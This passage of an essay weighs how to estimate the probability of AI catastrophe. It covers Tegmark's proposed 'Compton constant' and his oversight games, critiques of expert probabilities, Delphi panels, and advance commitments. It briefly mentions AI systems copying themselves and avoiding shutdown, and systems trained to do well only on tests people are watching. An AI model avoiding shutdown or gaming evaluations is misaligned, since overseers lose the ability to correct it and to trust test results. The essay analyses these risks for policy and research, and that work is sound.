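Finally, biologists had decades to study K-12, and a collider has a fixed design, but AI developers replace their systems within months. By the time a reassuring study appears, the system it examined may no longer be in use. Redesign can also make a danger, and the warnings about it, obsolete, as when Drexler gave up free-living assemblers in favor of factories. But factories were both safer and more efficient, so manufacturers had no reason to build the dangerous design. AI companies have a commercial reason to build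 systems that act independently for longer, because customers pay for work they do not have to supervise. Unless that incentive changes, redesign seems less likely to reduce the danger than it was with grey goo.

AI therefore lacks most of what settled the earlier cases. This is a reason not to take reassurance about AI from them, but it is not evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

### The Compton constant

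In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed that AI developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superhuman AI. Tegmark wants companies to calculate it before they build such a system, as he believes Compton's colleagues calculated the probability of a catastrophe before the first atomic test.

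Tegmark and his co-authors studied games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one, for example by judging a debate or looking for a hidden flaw in computer code. They rated the players with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games in 11. They then considered a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system. For a total gap of 400 points, they calculated that the chain would succeed about 52% of the time in the debate game and about 9% in a war game. Tegmark's own estimate of the constant is above 90% if companies keep racing.

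The proposal would make companies reveal their assumptions and let outsiders compare their figures. The history behind its name supports it less, because the physicists at Los Alamos never calculated a probability of ignition, only a safety factor under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Companies would follow that work more closely if they tested whether a system stays under control under the worst plausible version of every uncertain assumption, and published the margin.

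Performance in a game may also be a poor guide to the control of a real system, whose overseers can limit its access to money, networks and computing power. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for a flawed argument raises very low estimates but lowers very high ones. For example, if a model puts the risk at 90% but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 10% if it were wrong, the overall estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, which is lower but still alarming.

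A company calculating its own constant would have a stake in the answer, too. By Pearl Buck's account, the calculated risk of ignition fell just under Compton's limit of three in a million. A company with a limit to meet and dozens of uncertain inputs could probably choose those inputs so that its estimate also fell just under the limit, without lying.

### Doing without a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on these estimates, particularly decisions to impose costly restrictions. They point out that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers in the same city, but AI extinction has no such record. There is also no theory for calculating the risk, as there is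 for an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have measured. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, even when they are given as precise numbers.

The sensitivity of survey answers to wording suggests that their criticism of the evidence is largely right. It is less clear what governments should do instead. Beard and colleagues argue that anyone who has to weigh one danger against another needs to quantify them. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is also acting on a judgment about probability, though an unstated one. An estimate that is too vague to justify a ban can still justify a less expensive measure. If the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20%, a modest testing program is worth its cost at either end.

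In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a policy position that depends less on such estimates. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on the pace of human and organizational change. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense.

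Resilience is attractive because it helps against many dangers, including accidents and misuse that nobody doubts. It also leaves room to learn, as the NIH did when it issued strict rules in 1976 and relaxed them later. The weak point is the assumption that slow-moving human organizations will hold AI back. They would do so much less if AI systems came to do most research and act on the results themselves. Resilience also works by helping people recover from a disaster, so it is worth least in the scenario that worries people most, where there is no recovery. Whoever decides how much of the budget should go to preventing that scenario will still have to estimate its probability.

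### Better panels and advance commitments

For those who do want numbers, Beard and colleagues recommend *structured elicitation*, a planned procedure for getting estimates from experts. The best-known form is the Delphi technique, in which participants answer separately and usually anonymously. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, revise their own, and repeat the process, which a survey answered once in a few minutes doesn't allow. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague and to change one's mind without embarrassment.

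Experience with AI suggests that a good procedure can reveal disagreements that go deeper than misunderstanding, but cannot remove them. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried experts 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried experts' from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their change to the discussion.

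Rewards for accuracy also work badly here. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats a warning that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, can safely predict that humanity will survive, because no one would be alive to care about points if they were wrong.

Panels also inherit the blind spots of whoever chooses their members, as happened at Asilomar and at the 2019 meeting on mirror cells. In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call on scholars of existential risk to state their moral and empirical assumptions, use a wider range of methods and involve more people in the judgment. Opening the estimates to everyone is harder to defend, since members of the public were much less accurate than experts at forecasting in the 2022 tournament. The public has a stronger claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

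The remaining proposal is that people who publish an estimate should also publish what would change it. The adversarial collaboration asked its participants to do this. One of their best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics doubted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views. The worried experts said they would worry less if AI progressed for years without such abilities appearing.

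Commitments like these would help expose conclusions that people keep after the arguments for them have weakened. If CERN's reviewers had written in 2003 how much their confidence depended on Hawking radiation, readers could have checked whether that confidence fell in 2004, when a prominent theorist raised doubts. Readers can also check whether a forecaster's commitments are consistent. Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk at 10%, sees a 30% chance of a bad test result, and says that result would raise her estimate to 20%. To be consistent, she must also say that a good result would lower it to about 6%. If she says a good result would not change her estimate, either her 10% is too low or she is not treating the test as evidence.

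One practical objection is that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration mostly named different evidence. The worried experts cared most about research on alignment, while the skeptics cared about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, so a result that changed one group's estimates might not change the other's. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That is honest, but it means the members of a group could all wait for one another. Another objection is that companies can train systems to do well on any test they know people are watching.

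A more serious objection is that forecasters may not be able to list in advance the evidence that would change their estimates. In 1984 a careful panel on ozone would probably have listed new measurements of gas reactions as the evidence most likely to change its forecast, and nobody would have listed the ice clouds over Antarctica that turned out to matter. A forecaster can partly allow for this by stating how much of her estimate covers mechanisms that no one has yet described, and by promising to reconsider the whole estimate if one is discovered.
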